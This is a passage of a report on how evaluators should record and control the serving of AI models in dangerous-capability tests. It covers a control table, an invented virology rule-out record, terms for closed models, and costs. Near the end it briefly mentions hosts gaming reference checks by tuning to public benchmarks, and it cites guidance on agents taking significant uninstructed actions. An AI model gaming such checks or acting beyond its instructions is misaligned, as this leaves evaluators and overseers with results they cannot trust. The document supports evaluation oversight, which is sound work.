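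| Router | Router and API version, routing rule, the provider and model behind each request where available, and whether retries or fallbacks were on |

Evaluators who host a model should also release their software environment where possible, for example as a container (a package containing the engine and everything it depends on). When evaluators use a router and can fix neither the route nor the model version, Pape and colleagues advise them to describe the results as time-dependent. They also ask evaluators to publish a score for each question, so that others can compare set-ups question by question.

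Reporting how a model was served doesn't prevent a bad score, but it makes one easier to find later. In August 2025, an evaluator who had recorded only the model's name next to a gpt-oss-120b score would have had no reason to check it against Microsoft's explanation, but one who had also recorded "Azure, effort high" and the date could have seen that the explanation applied and withdrawn the score.

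### Controls at three levels

An evaluation that might lead to the release of a dangerous model needs stricter controls than informal prompt testing. The table gives controls for three levels of work. Items in plain text follow published recommendations, cited in the last column, while those in *italics* are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Control | Exploratory work | Published comparison | Verdict behind a scaling decision | Source |
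|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Any endpoint, with the provider's name on record | A named provider, *the same one throughout* | *Chips the evaluator controls, or a host that has passed the checks below* | The Network |
| Precision | *The advertised label* | Precision, *including activations and cache if known* | Exact files and precision, *matching the developer's release* | Pape and colleagues |
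| Engine version | *Optional* | Engine and version, *or "unknown"* | Engine and version in a saved container, and a second engine for comparison | Pape and colleagues |
| Settings | Sampling settings and reasoning effort | All settings and the chat template | The same, chosen on separate questions before the scored run | The Network, Pape and colleagues |
| Pinning | *None* | *Dated model name, router fallbacks off* | *Weights and software that stay frozen during the test* | – |
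| Check before the run | A few questions, and a look at the replies | Rough agreement with a published score | *Agreement within a stated tolerance, on a test of the same type* | The Network |
| Check after the run | *None* | *Repeat of the first check if the test took over a day* | *Repeat of the first check, plus known questions mixed into the run* | – |
| Repeats | *One run* | Five runs | *Five runs, or more if the margin requires it* | Princeton University |
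| Logs | *Prompts and replies* | Full logs, with a score for each question | The same, *kept for as long as the verdict stands* | The Network, Pape and colleagues |
| Notice of changes | *None* | System fingerprints, if available | *Written promise from the host to give notice before any change* | Pape and colleagues |
| Expiry | *End of the project* | Test date, with a label of "time-dependent" if hosted | *Six months, or sooner after a relevant change* | Pape and colleagues |

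The purpose of the test determines the starting level of controls, which the evaluator can then adjust for how close the score is to the mark. As a rough guide, a rule-out within 10 points of the mark needs the strictest controls, because ordinary differences between endpoints could reverse it. If a model scores 25% on a question-and-answer test with a mark of 50%, the evaluator could use the middle set of controls for the rule-out, even if a scaling decision depends on the result. The same score on an agent test would not be enough by itself.

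A score above the threshold needs fewer controls than a score below it, because a serving fault rarely gives a model an ability it lacks. The evaluator mainly has to confirm that the intended model answered and that it didn't find the answers online or exploit a loophole in the test.

The reference check also sets the smallest margin the evaluator can accept. If the check could have missed a loss of 4 points, the evaluator should rule out a capability only if the score would stay below the threshold with 4 points added. A check on GPQA Diamond can't do much better than 4 points. The added margin is sensible because faults usually lower scores.

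Checks before and after the run can both miss a fault that comes and goes in between, such as one that appears only when a server is busy. Evaluators can help catch such faults by mixing some public questions with known results into the run, because these go through the endpoint at the same time as the real test. With 20 such questions per run, only a severe fault would be noticeable.

**Logs** are the evaluator's responsibility, especially if the host has promised to keep no data. Evaluators of powerful agents have a second reason to keep them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a voluntary guide to incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and retaining evidence is one of its ten practices. (CAISI appears there under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

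**Expiry** is the control with the least support in published guidance. Neither the Network nor Pape and colleagues set a date after which a result lapses, though AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time. The six-month limit is a judgement, and matches the longest gap that Anthropic allows between its Risk Reports. What an attacker can get out of the same downloaded weights tends to grow, because prompts and agent software improve. A verdict on a hosted product should lapse sooner if the product's weights, filters or reasoning settings change, or if the product fails an identity check.

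### A completed serving record

The record below describes an invented evaluation of an invented open-weight model. The evaluator wants to know whether the weights, without tools, score below 50% on a private test of 200 virology questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Rule-out for the weights; supports a decision on further training |
| Model | Example-200B, the developer's release of 3 September 2026; hash of every file saved |
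| Precision | Weights at 8 bits, as released; activations and attention cache at 16 bits |
| Hosting | Four rented Nvidia B200 chips, no other users |
| Main engine | vLLM, code version 7c1e09d, in a saved container |
| Second engine | SGLang, code version 41fa2b6, in a saved container |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, high reasoning effort, no repetition penalty, output limit of 64,000 tokens |
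| Prompt | Developer's chat template; exact text of every prompt saved |
| Filters | None outside the model |
| Check before, 5 October | GPQA Diamond, four runs on vLLM: 84.1%, against the developer's 84.8%; one run on SGLang: 83.8% |
| Scored runs, 6–8 October | vLLM: 36.5%, 38.0%, 35.5%, 37.0%, 38.0% (average 37.0%); SGLang: 38.5%, 37.5% (average 38.0%) |
| Check during | 20 GPQA questions mixed into each run: 119 of 140 correct (85.0%) |
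| Check after, 9 October | GPQA Diamond, four runs on vLLM: 84.5% |
| Failures | Three timeouts, all rerun; two answers reached the output limit and were still wrong when rerun with 128,000 tokens |
| Refusals | Four, all on vLLM, counted as wrong; they lower its average by at most 0.4 points |
| Changes during the test | None to the weights, containers or chips |
| Upper bound | 43.6% from the higher-scoring engine; 47.6% if the checks missed a loss of 4 points |
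| Verdict | Below the mark |
| Not covered | Agent tasks, further training, lower-precision copies |
| Expiry | 9 April 2027, or earlier if a better way of eliciting the ability appears |
| Logs | Held by the evaluator; available to government reviewers on request |

The upper bound uses the second engine because someone who downloads the weights can run them on either engine. The one-point difference between the engines could easily be due to chance.

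The entries for failures and refusals let a reader judge the score without seeing the virology questions. If the record had contained only "37%, vLLM", a reader couldn't have told whether some of the wrong answers were refusals or had been cut off.

The "not covered" entry matters most if someone quotes the verdict later. A company that wanted to release an agent built on this model would need to test separately whether its tool calls work, because this evaluation does not cover that.

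### Terms for testing a closed model

An evaluator who tests a closed model through its public API can record everything Pape and colleagues ask for and still not know how the developer served the model. Finding out requires the developer's cooperation, which in the United States often depends on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful.

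The following terms would help. Apart from the reporting advice already described, they are inferences from the faults and incidents in earlier sections.

The most important requirement is a **frozen snapshot**. The developer would serve the same weights with the same engine and settings at a private address from the first reference check to the last, then store a copy for retesting. The developer could also give the evaluator a hash of the weights on the first day. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an auditor inside the company could later hash the released model's weights and check whether the two hashes match. If they differed, the evaluator would know the weights had changed, but not by how much.

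**A statement of differences** would explain how the snapshot compares with the product that customers receive. It should cover:

- any training after the snapshot
- the system prompt and available tools
- filters, and any weaker model that answers blocked requests
- reasoning effort and output limits
- precision, inference engine and type of chip
- faster or cheaper versions sold under the same name

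The developer should also run several hundred public questions on both versions and share the result for each question, because a list of the differences can't show how much they matter. With 500 questions, the comparison could detect a change of about 4 points. The evaluator would run the private hazard questions on both versions itself, without showing the questions to the developer.

During the test, the developer should give **notice of serving changes** before making them, so that the evaluator can pause and repeat the reference check. After the test, notice within a few days of a change to the precision, engine, filters or default reasoning effort is probably enough.

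Developers can't give notice of bugs they haven't found, so the agreement should require an incident report once they find one, with the dates, models and share of requests affected. Anthropic's account of its 2025 bugs included most of that information, but OpenAI's brief confirmation of the Codex faults in May 2026 did not.

For each reply, the developer should also report which model answered, whether a filter intervened and why the answer ended, so that evaluators can interpret it. Token probabilities and hardware attestation would also help, if the developer supports them.

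If a developer refuses some of these terms, the evaluator can still publish, but it should list the terms it received and limit its verdict to match. For example, "below the mark on the endpoint the developer provided between 5 and 9 October" may be defensible when an unqualified "below the mark" is not. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's innovation department, also recommends disclosing the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Whether the developer hosts the test and can see the questions is an important part of that relationship.

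### Costs and objections

These controls delay the verdict, which developers often want within days. Moonshot AI's checks for Kimi K2.6, for example, took about 15 hours. An evaluator can save time by starting the hazard test immediately and withholding the verdict until the reference checks are complete, though some of the work is wasted if the checks fail. Until they pass, it is safer to assume that the evaluator has not ruled out the capability.

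Extra answers add a modest cost to a question-and-answer test. The invented evaluation used 1,400 answers for its score and 1,922 for its checks. At the 45 cents per task that Artificial Analysis estimated for the cheapest GLM-5.3 endpoint, the checks would cost about $865, though longer or shorter answers would change that figure. Long agent tasks cost far more, and renting eight or sixteen chips while an engineer fixes a template can easily cost more than the test itself.

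The Network considers it an open question what evaluators with little money should prioritise. Keeping to one provider, saving the replies, counting cut-off answers and reading a few failures catch many of the worst faults and require almost no extra computing, so they are a sensible place to start. Evaluators can leave testing on a second inference engine until the score is close to the threshold.

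**Trade secrets** are a more serious objection. A provider's precision, chip type and batching rules reveal something about its costs, which a developer may not want competitors to know. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly divides biology results in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* into those to publish, those to share with trusted experts and those to keep private.

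Serving details could follow the same pattern. The evaluator would state in the public record that it had seen the precision and engine version and that neither changed during the test. Only the evaluator and, where necessary, a government reviewer would see the details themselves. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, but they would know what it had checked. A provider that won't disclose its precision even in confidence is a poor choice for ruling out a capability when the model scores close to the threshold.

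ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. A host could game a reference check by tuning its service to pass a well-known public benchmark. Changing the check questions between evaluations and including tasks similar to the hazard test would make this harder.

Strict controls can also make tests less realistic. A frozen model running on idle chips with its filters off differs from the product customers use, and the Network advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as practical. This difference is intentional when evaluators are judging the weights, but to judge the product, they should test the live service and record its state, even if that makes the result harder to repeat.

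It is often worth testing both the frozen snapshot and the live product. Suppose the snapshot answers 38 of 100 hazard questions correctly and the live product answers 20 of the same questions correctly. If the logs show that a filter blocked 15 of the 18 correct answers that were lost, most of the gap comes from a safeguard, and the other three could be due to chance or a serving fault. Evaluators should use the snapshot's 38% score when judging the capability of the weights.
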